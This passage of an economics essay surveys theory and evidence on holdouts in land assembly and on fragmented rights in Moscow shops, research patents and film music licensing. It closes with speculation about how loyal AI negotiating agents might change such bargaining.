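Cancellable purchases are a burden for owners too, since a household that has signed one still doesn't know whether it will move. Miceli and Segerson warn that owners may put off worthwhile investments if they cannot rely on the sale. The developer will also spend too little on plans before buying, because the owners capture most of any value that better plans add. With three purchases, their share is seven-eighths if the purchases are final and still three-quarters if they are cancellable.

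The developer's share also shrinks as the number of owners grows. On our street of ten houses, dividing the $1 million equally among eleven parties leaves the developer about $91,000, which may not cover the architects' fees. In Cai's 2003 model, which uses contingent contracts, the buyer's gain is close to zero when there are many sellers. Theorists disagree about who gains from the order of sale. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem* (Swope, Schmitt and colleagues, 2010) reports that theory favours the first seller under contingent contracts and the last under final ones, though its laboratory subjects behaved differently.

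Contingent contracts do nothing about Cournot's problem or private minimum prices. In the earlier example with nine owners, the buyer already bought all or nothing, and nine-tenths of the sales still failed. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* finds that a buyer can reach an efficient outcome by making each trade depend on what the other parties do. But with many parties and some noise, no single party is likely to affect the result, and the outcome becomes inefficient again.

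### Offers to everyone at once

The developer could instead make all the owners take-it-or-leave-it offers at the same time. Menezes and Pitchford (2000) observe that this would be efficient when the minimum prices are known, and that the developer would keep the whole surplus. In the three-parcel example, the developer would offer each owner 20 and make a profit of 60.

The plan works only if the owners believe that the developer will leave. If two accept and the third refuses, the developer owns two parcels that are useless without the third and has a strong reason to come back with a better offer. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2009), in *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout*, study this situation with owners whose minimum prices are zero. In their model, the developer makes offers to all the remaining owners in one round, they make offers to the developer in the next, and anyone who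 agrees is paid in cash immediately. An owner who alone refuses becomes the last one left and can get about half the project's value. An offer that everybody accepts in the same round must therefore give each owner about half. With two owners, that leaves almost nothing for the developer, and with three, the payments would exceed the project's value.

If the sellers can all see one another's offers, the buyer can avoid this problem. The buyer offers everyone nothing, and all but one accept. The last seller then gets about half the value in the next round, and the buyer keeps the rest. The others accept because the buyer would walk away if two or more parcels were still missing, leaving them with nothing anyway. That threat is believable as long as the buyer has an alternative that pays something, however little. Without one, the buyer gains almost nothing when everyone is patient. Even with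 open offers, bargaining can still fail because the buyer gives up at the start.

If each seller sees only their own offer, negotiations break down completely. Suppose a buyer facing two sellers plans to buy cheaply from the first, then pay the second half the value a round later. Because the first seller cannot see the second's offer, the buyer would do better to offer the second seller half straight away and save a round. The first seller can work this out and see that refusing would make them the last one left, so they also demand half. This leaves nothing for the buyer, who gives up immediately.

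Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta find that conditional offers, where the buyer buys from everyone or no one, make an efficient deal possible again. The developer could also promise everyone the same rate. *A sequential bargaining protocol for land rental arrangements* (Valencia-Toledo and Vidal-Puga, 2020) shows that a tenant who needs all the land does better with one price per unit than with a separate price for each owner.

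### Buying in secret

Private developers often buy through intermediaries so that owners don't realise a larger project is under way. An owner who thinks an ordinary buyer wants the parcel has no reason to ask for a share of 120. If all three owners sell for 25, the developer pays 75 and keeps 45.

This protection lasts only as long as the secret. If the third owner finds out after the other two have sold, the last parcel costs 70, which brings the total to 120 and leaves the developer no profit. If the news gets out after the first sale, the developer pays 35 and then 70 for the other two parcels, for a total of 130. The developer still finishes, because losing 10 is better than losing the 25 already spent. A developer who expects a leak may not start. Governments can rarely buy in secret, since they have to debate their plans in public.

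An owner who doesn't know about the project can't hold it up. But once the owners do know, Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's results suggest that the developer is better off if every owner can see what the others have been offered.

### A second site

An alternative site helps the buyer, as it did in Cournot's model, but only under certain conditions. Sarkar and Gupta (2022), in *Bargaining for Assembly*, represent parcels as points on a map and join two points if the buyer can use those parcels together. The buyer needs a connected chain of a certain length, such as three plots for a flyover. A seller is critical if every workable chain includes that seller's parcel. The buyer can capture the whole surplus within two rounds if everyone is patient enough, no seller is critical, and at least two chains tie for the lowest total of the sellers' minimum prices. Sellers on the tied chains then undercut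 each other until they earn nothing above their minimum.

A single critical seller, whose parcel is needed for every version of the project, sharply reduces the buyer's share of the surplus. If two possible routes for a road both cross the same farm, the choice of route gives the developer no bargaining power over that farmer. When each round of bargaining reduces the value by 5%, one critical seller limits the buyer to about 51% of the surplus. Two critical sellers limit the buyer to less than 3%, however many substitutes there are for the other parcels.

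The second site must also be nearly as cheap as the first. Suppose the three-parcel developer could build on another site where the minimum prices add up to 80 instead of 60. The developer can then keep at most 40 of the 60 in surplus, because the owners of the cheaper site can raise their prices until the other site is just as attractive.

Even an equally cheap second site gives the developer less leverage once it starts buying. With two parcels already paid for, moving to the other site means buying three new ones for 60. The third owner can therefore ask for up to 60 before moving becomes cheaper. To keep the threat of moving credible, the developer has to settle with all the owners on one site together or take options on both sites.

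Rival owners may also stop competing. Sarkar and Gupta give an example in which a buyer needs one item and two sellers each have one. Both sellers ask for about half the surplus, and each is ready to drop to the minimum price in the next round if the other undercuts. Neither gains by undercutting if a deal made one round later is still worth more than about 71% as much to both.

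## Land assembly: what laboratories and property markets show

We need to know an owner's minimum price to tell a holdout from a sincere refuser. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets that price. If a student's screen shows that a parcel is worth 80 points to them and they turn down 90, they are holding out. In real property markets, researchers can't observe the minimum price, so they have to infer it from sale prices, building permits and old maps.

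### Holding out is common but seldom fatal

In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) ran six versions of a game in which a deal needed several people's agreement. They varied the bargaining rules, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. People held out under every set of rules, and doing so was profitable on average. Both sides opened more aggressively when they had several rounds instead of one. But nearly all the multi-round games ended in a deal, so they wasted less surplus than the single-round games.

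Winn and McCarter (2016), in *Who's Holding Out?*, review this and later experiments. When bargaining could run for several rounds, between 0% and 41.4% of the deals failed, with an average of 8.7%. They also point out that nearly all of the designs were flawed because sellers paid a cost if they sold but got nothing from keeping their property. These sellers could gain only by getting a high price, whereas a household that doesn't sell can go on living in its house.

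In Winn and McCarter's own experiment, the land had value to the sellers even if they didn't sell it. The 150 student participants earned about $16 each on top of a $7 fee. In the basic version, a buyer needed two parcels from two sellers. Each parcel was worth between 50 and 100 points to its seller, and the pair was worth between 100 and 250 to the buyer. Everyone knew these ranges, but each participant knew only their own exact value. In about a third of negotiations, the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer. The buyer made private, contingent offers for up to five rounds, and the sellers could only accept or reject them. Each round without a deal reduced everyone's earnings by 5%.

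A sale was worth making in 32 of the 45 negotiations, and the buyer completed 23 of those sales. In five of the nine failures, a seller had turned down an offer above the parcel's value. In the other four, no seller had done so, and the buyer had offered too little.

Winn and McCarter conclude that buyers hold out more than sellers do. They found that sellers turned down a profitable offer 22.6% of the time, while the buyer's last offer was below the level that would have maximised the buyer's expected profit 60% of the time. The comparison probably understates sellers' willingness to hold out, because most buyers offered little and many sellers never received a profitable offer. A seller who rejects 58 for a parcel worth 80 counts as sincere, even if the same seller would also have rejected 90.

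The penalty for delay also made refusal worse for sellers than it usually is outside the laboratory, where a household that turns down a developer keeps the full value of its house. In the experiment, the penalty reduced the value of the land as well as any profit, so a seller whose parcel was worth 80 points at the start had only 60 after five failed rounds. Selling for 65 in the first round was better than refusing to the end. Sellers often accepted less than their parcel's value, and Winn and McCarter suspect they did so to avoid the penalty.

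Even so, the four failures in which no owner held out matter for our street. The developer's agent is also a faithful advocate and has the same reason to offer too little as the households' agents have to ask for too much. When a purchase collapses, an owner is not necessarily the cause.

### What makes failure rarer

Competition helped most. In a second version of their experiment, Winn and McCarter let the buyer turn to another seller, whose single parcel was worth 80% as much to the buyer as the original pair. The table shows the share of available value lost in each version. Available value includes what the land was worth to its owners, so these percentages are smaller than they would be as shares of the gains from trade.

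| Cause of loss | No alternative | Second-best parcel available |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 15.0% | 8.1% |
| Worthwhile purchases that failed | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Buying the wrong land, or land its owners valued more | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Total | 18.1% | 11.5% |

Sellers of the original parcels now refused a profitable offer in only 6.7% of cases, and the average negotiation took 2.7 rounds instead of 4.2. But buyers often settled for the wrong land, choosing the more valuable option only about two-thirds of the time when there was a gain to make. A third version let the buyer force a sale, at a price that both sides could spend money to influence. This nearly eliminated delay but still lost 18.6% of the value, mostly to that spending.

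Closer substitutes reduce holdouts even more. Winn and McCarter describe an experiment from *The holdout problem and urban sprawl* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2011) in which the buyer needed only two of three parcels and each round of delay cost 10%. All 64 groups reached a deal, in fewer than two rounds on average. In another experiment, by Parente and Winn, a computerised buyer made a single round of offers to three owners and again needed two parcels. The purchase failed in 6 of 768 cases. In theory, rival sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so, but these students didn't. When the buyer needed more sellers, delays grew longer and more purchases failed.

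Making delay expensive is a less attractive remedy. In the working-paper version of the 2011 study, Swope, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) report that delay costs reduced holding out but left both buyers and sellers with less money.

The form of contract also mattered, broadly as the theory of contingent contracts predicts. Swope and colleagues had one buyer deal with two sellers who knew each other's values and lost nothing by waiting. Final purchases led to more delay and more failed agreements than contingent ones. Sellers also bargained harder when the buyer dealt with them one at a time rather than together. But Swope and colleagues did not find the advantage from selling last that most models predict. They also doubted that better contracts would solve the whole problem, and thought a full solution might need subsidies or compulsory purchase.

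Contingent offers can still fail if owners expect one another to refuse. Suppose a developer needs two of three plots, each worth 20 to its owner, and offers 30 for each on condition that at least two owners accept. An owner who expects both neighbours to refuse will end up with 20 either way, so all three may refuse. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tried to fix this in an experiment, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), by promising a bonus to anyone who accepts if the project then fails. With a bonus of 2, accepting alone is worth 22, so it no longer makes sense for all three to refuse. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus raised the number of sales by 35%, and enough owners sold for the project to go ahead almost twice as often.

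The owners in that experiment had a particular reason to refuse, because those who didn't sell could earn more than those who did, provided that enough others sold. This happens in real neighbourhoods when a new development raises the value of the houses next door, and the laboratory study *Land-Assembly and Externalities* treats it as an obstacle as important as the holdout. On our street of ten houses, the project needs every plot, so nobody can stay and benefit from the finished flats. The bonus would still give a pessimistic owner a reason to accept, but it wouldn't sway an owner who thinks refusing will bring a better offer.

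### What developers pay for land they combine

Most market studies look for a premium, meaning a higher price for land that the buyer will join to neighbouring land. *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City* (Brooks and Lutz, 2016) gives the best-known estimate, based on property records from Los Angeles County. It compares buyers who knocked down the house and rebuilt on the same plot with buyers who merged the plot with its neighbours. Both groups wanted only the land, but the buyers who merged plots paid 15% to 40% more for it.

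The premium on completed projects suggests that other projects are missing, but it does not directly measure the sum that holdouts extract. Suppose two small plots are worth $1 million each, and a double plot is worth $2.6 million because it can take a block of flats. If combining plots were easy, developers would keep doing it, and the growing supply of double plots would bring their price down until it exceeded $2 million only by the cost of combining them. A lasting gap larger than that cost means that something is stopping developers. They then compete for the few plots that they can combine, and the owners of those plots collect the gain.

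The argument depends on two assumptions, set out in the working-paper version, *Sclerosis of the City* (Brooks and Lutz, 2010). Any developer must be free to enter the market, so that none can keep the gain, and the obstacles must work by restricting the supply of combined plots. If either assumption fails, the premium will probably understate the problem. For example, delays that cost the developer money reduce what the developer can pay for land, so there might be no premium even where strategic delay is common.

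The range is wide largely because the methods differ. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts (2021), in *Hold out in land assembly for residential development*, explain that Brooks and Lutz got 34% to 42% by comparing different parcels and adjusting for their recorded features, but only 15% to 21% from repeat sales, which compare prices for the same parcel at different dates. Repeat sales cancel out any lasting advantage of the parcel, so developers had probably been picking better parcels than the records could show. The lower figures therefore seem safer. The working paper had put the premium at 50% to 65%.

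They are also close to what researchers have found elsewhere. Cunningham (2013) estimates a premium of 18% in Seattle. Fu, McMillen and Somerville, in *Land assembly*, studied more than 700 land sales in Hong Kong, and Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts report the premium there as 14% to 20%. In their own study of Flanders, Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts find a premium of 17% for plots with a building and none for empty plots.

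### Is the premium a sign of holding out?

A premium could have many causes, so these studies also look for patterns that holding out would produce. One is that small plots should sell for more per square foot. A small plot can block a project as well as a large one can, and its owner knows that doubling the price will barely affect the developer's budget. Cunningham finds this pattern, as do Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts. It is extreme in the working paper by Brooks and Lutz, where a plot 10% larger than another in the same assembly sold for 9% to 10% less per square foot, so each owner received roughly the same sum whatever the size of the plot.

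We would expect that result if developers were paying for owners' power to block the project rather than for their land, but also if owners were honest about the lowest price they would accept. Moving a family out of a small house costs about as much as moving one out of a large house, and owners may be as attached to a small home as to a large one. Their minimum price per square foot would then be higher on small plots.

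Brooks and Lutz also find that large plots are more likely to be assembled, although small ones have more to gain from it. A plot that is 10% larger has a 0.1 percentage point higher chance, from a base of about 1%. Developers evidently prefer to deal with fewer owners. They might be avoiding holdouts or just want fewer contracts to draw up, and cheap AI agents would help a lot with the contracts.

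In theory, the last owner to sell should also get a higher price. In Flanders, the last plot with a building on it sold for about 9% more than the others. This supports the theory, but the premium is much smaller than in the three-parcel model with resale, where the last owner got almost twice as much as the first. In Hong Kong, the last lot also sold at a premium, but other lots that developers bought later in the process sold at a discount.

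In Flanders, some projects combined empty plots with built ones at the same location, and only the owners of the built plots got a premium. This is harder to explain, because an empty plot in the middle of a site blocks the project just as effectively as a house does. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts report that differences in owners' minimum prices, which could arise because people need more money to leave their homes, do not account for the premium. Their test is indirect, because no land register records minimum prices. They suggest that owners of empty plots may have less bargaining power, but leave the question open.

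Land-use rules are another possible cause. The American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016), which summarizes the Los Angeles study, notes that zoning that forbids large buildings makes large sites scarce in much the same way as holdouts do. Soltas and Gruber's *Putting a Price on Permitting* (2026) reports that developers in Los Angeles County pay 50% more for land that comes with building permits ready to issue than for land without approval. Sales of such land totaled $353 million in 2024. If plots for assembly came with permits more often than other plots did, part of their premium would be the price of the permit. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts found that limits on floor space, at least, did not explain the Flemish premium.

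### Projects that never happened

Sale prices don't show how many projects holdouts block, because the worst holdouts never sell. Suppose developers plan a hundred projects and can afford to pay owners up to 30% above the market price. On some streets every owner asks for 15% above it, and on the others one owner insists on 60%. The sales records will show a premium of 15% whether holdouts block five of the projects or ninety-five.

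This is why the economists Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman complained in 2007 of "the lack of reliable estimates of the frequency and cost of holdouts" (quoted in the online article *Holdout Problem (Land Assembly)*). They thought that without such estimates nobody could tell whether private bargaining or government intervention did less harm. Brooks and Lutz have since shown that too little land assembly probably takes place in Los Angeles, but their method does not reveal how many projects are missing or which of them a holdout blocked.

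Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts come closest to observing failures directly. Developers in Flanders can apply for a permit on land they don't own, so the permit files include projects that never went ahead. The sample covers 17,875 permits for blocks of flats between 2007 and mid-2017. Parcels in planned assemblies were less likely to have anything new built on them than similar parcels in single-plot projects, and the smaller parcels in an assembly were even less likely to. However, projects with more parcels were no more likely to fail, contrary to the models in the earlier sections. Perhaps developers apply for a permit on a ten-plot site only when they already expect the owners to agree.

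The permit files don't record why a project stopped. A bank may have withdrawn its loan, or another developer may have won a permit for the same land. The files also leave out developers who considered a street but went elsewhere because it had too many owners.

Researchers can use historians' maps to study the missing projects without observing any sales. Until 1868, Japan's regional lords had to keep large estates in Tokyo, scattered among districts of much smaller plots. The new government then released the estates onto the market. Yamasaki, Nakajima and Teshima (2020), in *From Samurai to Skyscrapers*, divided central Tokyo into 100-metre squares and compared those inside the old estates with those outside, including squares on either side of an estate's boundary. The former estates still have larger lots today. If owners could easily combine and split land, 150 years of trading should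 have erased the difference.

The Tokyo result includes every cost of changing boundaries, so it would be misleading to treat it as a measure of holding out alone. Satake (2026) shows why in a similar study of Hokkaido, *Initial Land Allocation and Long-Run Land Development*, which compares districts where the first settlers' land was divided among many owners with districts where a few owners held it. Satake also attributes the lasting effect to transaction costs, but urban lots in the fragmented districts are now too large, so a shortage of large sites cannot explain the effect there. The best lot size also changes over time, and the blog Market Urbanism, in *Should governments nudge land assembly?*, takes Tokyo's history as a warning against official schemes to combine plots.

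In *The Effect of Land Supply for New Homes on Residential Investment*, Katz and Willen (2026) use New England tax records from 2007 to 2021 to map vacant land on which developers could build homes. Most of the plots are small, and in places with fewer large plots, house prices have grown faster and construction has responded less to that growth. In their simulations, joining small plots lowers house prices and increases construction without adding any land. But most of the vacant plots have no vacant neighbour, so a developer would have to buy and demolish the houses in between. Many of these projects might therefore fail the efficiency test even if every owner asked for an honest price.

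### The case that developers find a way round

A good deal of evidence suggests that voluntary land assembly often works, although the legal scholar Michael Heller wrote in 2008 that it rarely does. In Los Angeles County from 1999 to 2008, Brooks and Lutz counted 6 to 16 assemblies a year for every 100 homes that received a building permit, and one assembly can make room for dozens of homes. In Flanders, 43% of the permits for blocks of flats covered more than one parcel, though not all of those projects went ahead. Many developers can also absorb a premium of 15% to 20% on the land.

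Some developers hide their plans. In 1964, Walt Disney wanted a large area of Florida swamp that belonged to hundreds of owners. The American Economic Association describes how the company bought thousands of acres cheaply through shell companies before the *Orlando Sentinel* broke the story in October 1965. Prices then soared, but Disney kept buying. If other developers also hide their plans, as Cunningham suspects, the measured premium will understate what owners ask for when they know about the project.

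Other developers build around the owner who refuses. Edith Macefield turned down $750,000 for her house in Seattle in 2005, and a shopping mall now surrounds it on three sides. Her refusal may well have been sincere, in which case building around her was also the efficient outcome. Cunningham finds some evidence that the option to build around owners affects prices across the city. Parcels near the middle of a development seem to cost more than those at the edge, which a developer can more easily leave out.

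But holding out still causes losses when a project goes ahead elsewhere or in a worse shape. Developers who give up on city centres often build on the outskirts, where they can find larger plots, and people then have longer journeys to work. In Winn and McCarter's experiment, buyers who chose the less valuable of two worthwhile purchases gave up 2.2% of the total available value.

The sceptics' evidence also comes mostly from projects that could have been built elsewhere. Winn and McCarter accept that compulsory purchase may be necessary for a road through a mountain range with only one pass. A second pass, even a less convenient one, would weaken the case for compulsory purchase.

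## Fragmented rights in shops, patents and music

A developer who needs ten houses has to deal with ten owners, but several people can also hold rights over a single thing, such as a shop or a song. When each of them can stop anyone from using it, the thing is called an anticommons, and the danger is that people will use it too little. Michael Heller, the legal scholar who doubted that voluntary land assembly often works, made the term famous in a 1998 article, *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, in which he tried to explain a puzzle in Moscow.

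### Empty shops beside busy kiosks

In the early 1990s, many Moscow shops stood empty while traders sold almost everything from kiosks on the pavement. The mayor estimated in 1993 that the city had 16,000 kiosks. Heller argued that the shops stayed empty because privatisation had broken up the rights to each one. One body might have the right to sell a shop, another to lease it and another to occupy it, so a trader who wanted to move indoors needed them all to agree. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, counts thirteen official and semi-official bodies in Heller's account that had a say over commercial property.

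The Soviet system had also required many officials to agree before anyone could change the use of state property. But those officials had little independence, so their vetoes made little practical difference. After communism collapsed, anyone with a veto could demand payment for not using it.

Sawers thinks these vetoes explain very little. A kiosk costs much less to open than a shop, which matters when small businesses can't borrow. It is also easier to hide from tax inspectors, corrupt officials and gangs. Street trade dominates retail in most low-income countries, although few of their cities have the tangled property rights that Heller found in Moscow. A city can therefore have thousands of kiosks without an anticommons, but vetoes may still have kept some Moscow shops empty. Nobody has figures on how many shops were empty or why.

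Heller also found that flats belonging to one household passed quickly into private hands, while communal flats, in which several families shared a kitchen and bathroom, took much longer to turn back into single luxury homes. This is close to our street of ten houses, because the buyer of a communal flat needs every family to leave. Sawers replies that moving several poor families out for one rich one can take a long time even without too many vetoes. Some of those families may have been sincere refusers.

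Sawers also sees a problem with the definition, because people call something an anticommons only once they have decided that it is underused, which is a value judgement. The efficiency test from our street makes that judgement more precise. A shop is underused if it stands empty although a trader would pay more for it than the combined minimum prices of everyone with a veto. But those minimum prices are hard to observe in Moscow, as they are elsewhere.

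### The mirror image of overuse

The name anticommons comes from the better-known problem of the commons, such as a pasture that is overgrazed because everyone may use it. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) shows that the two problems are symmetrical in several respects.

The earlier example with nine owners can be turned into a commons by swapping prices for quantities. Suppose nine herders share a pasture. Let Q be the total number of animals, scaled so that the pasture is worthless when Q reaches 1, and suppose each unit of animals earns 1 − Q. A herder who keeps q therefore earns

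q(1 − Q)

The nine owners faced the same formula, so the answer is the same. Together the herders keep 0.9, although 0.5 would maximize their joint income, and they earn 0.09 instead of 0.25. Each herder ignores the grass that an extra animal takes from the other herds, just as each owner ignored how a higher price reduced the others' sales.

But people don't seem to treat commons and anticommons dilemmas alike. *From 'Tragedy' to 'Disaster'*, by Parisi, Vanneste and colleagues, reports two experiments comparing them. Participants behaved more opportunistically in the anticommons than in an equivalent commons, and the anticommons carried a greater risk of underuse. If the incentives were equivalent, some of the damage must come from how people think about a veto, which the formula leaves out.

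In *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, Depoorter and Vanneste (2004) ran experiments on how people price their share of a fragmented property and found that sellers tend to stick to their opening prices. Buyers have to negotiate the total down to what the project is worth, and if they expect this to cost too much, they may abandon a worthwhile project. AI agents could make those negotiations much cheaper, but they would help less if owners told their agents to treat opening prices as fixed limits.

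### Patents on the tools of medical research

Heller and another legal scholar, Rebecca Eisenberg, predicted in 1998 that patents would create an anticommons in medical research. Scientists had begun to patent gene fragments and other materials, methods and knowledge used to discover drugs, so a company might need licences from many owners to develop a single product. Heller and Eisenberg expected some negotiations to fail because arranging so many licences is expensive, universities and companies have different aims, and nobody knows what an early discovery is worth. Even if every owner agreed, the combined fees might exceed the value of the drug.

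The number of biotechnology patents issued each year in the United States did grow quickly, from about 2,000 in 1985 to more than 13,000 in 2000. To find out whether projects were failing as a result, Walsh, Arora and Cohen conducted 70 interviews for *Effects of Research Tool Patents and Licensing on Biomedical Innovation* (2003). They spoke with scientists, managers and lawyers, mostly from 10 drug companies, 15 biotechnology firms and 6 universities, and asked whether they knew of any project that had stopped because many patent owners could not agree. Of the 55 people who addressed the question, 54 could not name one.

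Most projects needed few licences. Heller and Eisenberg had used research on one kind of cell receptor as an example, because more than 100 patents seemed relevant to it. Two other researchers checked 135 patents that mentioned the receptor and concluded that a company screening for drugs would need few licences, if any. About ten of the industry interviewees told Walsh and colleagues how many patents they had to license for a typical project. A complicated project might involve 6 to 12 that they had to take seriously, but the usual number was zero.

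Most companies could also afford the fees. Royalties for all the tools used in developing a drug usually came to between 1% and 5% of sales. When the total threatened to make a project unprofitable, the patent owners often accepted less. The interviewees described only one project that ended because of combined royalties, and they blamed a manager who had carelessly agreed to too many of them.

Even an extreme case ended in agreement. Golden Rice, a variety enriched with beta-carotene, involved as many as 70 pieces of intellectual property and 15 pieces of physical property belonging to 31 institutions. After about a year of talks, Monsanto, Zeneca and others agreed to license it free of charge for use in poor countries. But the rice had no clear commercial value, so the owners gave up little by agreeing. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what they would have done with a large profit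 to divide.

Interviews are also a weak way to find projects that never started. One lawyer remembered a single case among "scores of projects" in which patents on research tools had put the firm off. Another said a project "never gets off the ground" when the patents look too formidable. Walsh and colleagues argue that hidden failures must be rare, because companies could not predict patent problems well enough to avoid them all. If many projects were at risk, some would have started and then visibly failed. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on interviewees being able and willing to talk about failures. One lawyer said patent fees had stopped projects but could not give details because of client confidentiality.

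Patents have blocked progress in other industries. Walsh and colleagues describe how the Marconi Company, the inventor Lee De Forest and AT&T spent about ten years deadlocked over radio patents, until the US Navy pushed for the creation of RCA in 1919. The Navy also had to arrange for aircraft makers to license patents to one another during the First World War. In medicine, Walsh and colleagues found some evidence that patents on genetic tests interfered with university research. Small firms also struggled with prices that large ones could afford. A start-up manager said access to one company's gene database would have cost several times the start-up's annual budget.

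Few projects stopped, because researchers found ways to continue. Some bought licences, invented a way around the patent, used public databases or challenged the patent in court. Others infringed it, often claiming informally that research was exempt. About a third of the industry interviewees said they would probably go ahead despite a rival's patent, provided they could patent their own drug. In *View from the Bench*, Pollock summarises a later survey of 1,125 academic researchers and writes that patents rarely held up research, mainly because researchers ignored them.

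This weakens the case against Heller and Eisenberg's prediction that negotiations among many patent owners would break down, because many researchers never negotiated. Pollock adds that patents have little effect, at least where researchers don't need physical material. A scientist can use a patented method without asking, but has to get a cell line from whoever holds it.

### Songs with several publishers

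Film-makers can't ignore copyright so easily, because their films are public. To use a recording, they need a licence from the record company and another for the underlying composition. Several publishers often share the rights to the composition because each represents different songwriters. For example, Universal owns 90% of Coldplay's "A Sky Full of Stars" and EMI owns 10%. US law lets one co-owner license a song without the others, but most other countries don't allow this, so film-makers usually negotiate with every publisher.

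Caoui and Galasso (2025), in *Fractional Ownership and Copyright Licensing*, studied 23,189 songs that charted in the US between 1958 and 2021. They checked which ones appeared in the 500 highest-earning films in the United States each year from 2000 to 2021. To measure how divided a song's ownership was, they squared each publisher's share and added the results. A song with one publisher scores 1, and a song split equally among five scores 0.2.

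About 15% of the songs appeared in at least one film. After adjusting for year, genre and chart success, Caoui and Galasso found that the tenth of songs with the most divided rights were 3.1 percentage points less likely to appear in a film, a reduction of about 20%. The difference fell to 1.6 points when they compared songs by the same performer, and that estimate was less certain.

Songs with more publishers may differ in other ways, so Caoui and Galasso also studied a merger. In 2012, a group led by Sony bought EMI's publishing business, and Sony began managing its songs. Film-makers who wanted a song that Sony and EMI had shared then had to deal with one fewer publisher. In an average year, films used about 2% of the songs in this part of the study. The table shows how much that figure rose after the merger, compared with songs that had belonged to neither company.

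| Songs | Change in yearly chance of use in a film |
|---|---|
| Shared by Sony and EMI, large fall in division | +1.7 points |
| Shared by Sony and EMI, small fall in division | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
| EMI but not Sony | +0.4 points |
| Sony but not EMI | +0.2 points (could be chance) |

If Sony had simply been better at selling songs to film-makers, the songs that had belonged to EMI alone should have gained about as much as those Sony and EMI had shared. Songs that Sony shared with Warner, which wasn't part of the merger, did not become more popular with film-makers. There were few shared songs, but this is the best evidence in this section that divided ownership itself prevents deals.

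The number of publishers mattered less than how evenly they split ownership of the song. This doesn't fit Cournot's model, in which a 10% owner with a veto is as much of an obstacle as a 90% owner. Caoui and Galasso suggest that a publisher that owns most of a song has good reason to pay the smaller owners to let it handle the licensing, because it loses most of the income when a deal fails. With five equal owners, none has enough at stake to organise the others.

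Divided ownership reduced the use of pop and rock songs by about 27%, compared with 15% for other genres. Caoui and Galasso think the effect is larger for pop and rock because film-makers can easily replace one pop song with another. They found a large effect in comedies, where almost any recent hit might do, and no clear effect in films about music. But so few songs appear in films about music that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half.

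A missing licence therefore doesn't necessarily block a film. Caoui and Galasso estimate that film-makers' surplus from songs would rise by only 1.6% to 4% if every song had a single owner. Songwriters lose more from divided ownership. In a rough calculation based on typical fees, pop songs with the most divided ownership earned $27,000 less from films than those with concentrated ownership.

### What would survive if agents enforced every right

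Researchers can ignore patents partly because enforcing them is often not worth the owner's trouble. Suppose a laboratory plans a project worth $150,000 that would infringe 40 patents. Each owner could charge $5,000 for a licence but would have to spend $20,000 to discover and pursue the infringement, so none does, and the project goes ahead. If AI agents cut the cost of enforcement to $100, every owner profits by asking for $5,000. The fees total $200,000, so the laboratory drops the project. If one owner waived the fee, the laboratory would still owe $195,000, more than the project is worth.

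Tolerated infringement is therefore the safeguard most at risk from loyal agents. It would survive where infringement is hard to detect, since an agent can search published papers for its principal's methods but can't watch work inside a laboratory. An agent might also tolerate an infringement if the research made its principal's patent more valuable. Otherwise, researchers would need a legal exemption to replace the informal one. Something similar happened in Moscow, where vetoes that had made little difference for decades became an obstacle once their holders could profit from them.

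Substitutes should remain a more reliable way around holdouts. Someone who invents a way around a patent doesn't infringe it, and AI might make such inventing easier. But a substitute helps less if its rights are also fragmented. The average charting song had about 1.5 publishers in 1958 and 6 in 2021, so a film-maker who gives up on one recent song may find just as many owners for the next. Some substitutes are also cheap only because nobody enforces the rights to them.

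Repeated dealing works when both sides have something to lose. A biotechnology executive told Walsh and colleagues that electronics companies in Japan build up huge collections of patents so that "Sony never sues Panasonic and Panasonic never sues Sony". Cheap enforcement makes the threat of being sued back stronger on both sides, so the truce could well hold. It does not protect a university laboratory or start-up with no patents to threaten with. In music, familiarity may matter more than threats. Caoui and Galasso found that divided ownership mainly put off less experienced music supervisors, who choose songs for films and arrange the licences. The experienced ones may have built relationships with publishers, or may just be better negotiators. An agent would preserve such relationships only if its mandate covered future deals as well as the current one.

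Standard licences are the most secure against holdouts, particularly when the law requires them. *Music Copyright* (2023) explains that in the United States, anyone who meets the legal conditions can record a new version of a previously recorded song, provided they keep its basic melody and character. The songwriters' publishers have no right to refuse, so they can't hold out, however many of them there are. Their agents could only make sure that they were paid. The publishers can still block the song's use in a film, because no such licence exists for that use.

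A voluntary standard licence is less secure, because an agent that can negotiate separately with every customer might charge each one the most it will pay instead of a standard price. Stanford and the University of California offered everyone their patented method for combining DNA from different organisms for about $10,000 a year plus 0.5% to 3% of sales. Several hundred companies signed up, and the universities earned about $200 million. Different prices for different customers could help poorer users. The genetics company Celera charged firms $5 million to $15 million a year for its database but university laboratories only $7,500 to $15,000. But if a project needs licences from many owners, and each owner's agent sets its own price, the total can again be too high.

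Agents could also make possible some of the deals that divided ownership now prevents. Film-makers often arrange music licences in the last weeks of editing, when they have little time to track down every publisher, and an agent could contact all six at once. Caoui and Galasso couldn't observe failed negotiations, so they don't know how many licences were lost because publishers were hard to track down and how many because publishers asked for too much. Agents would do most of the tracking down, but a publisher's loyal agent would have little reason to ask for less.

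## What changes when a loyal AI agent does the bargaining

Owners who bargain for themselves often settle before they have to because they get tired of the phone calls or don't want the neighbours to blame them for losing the sale. An AI agent has no such weaknesses unless its principal builds them in, which should make holdouts more common. But agents can also sign ten contracts in the same minute or read each other's instructions, which human owners can't do, and these abilities could save projects that now fail.

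### What makes human owners settle

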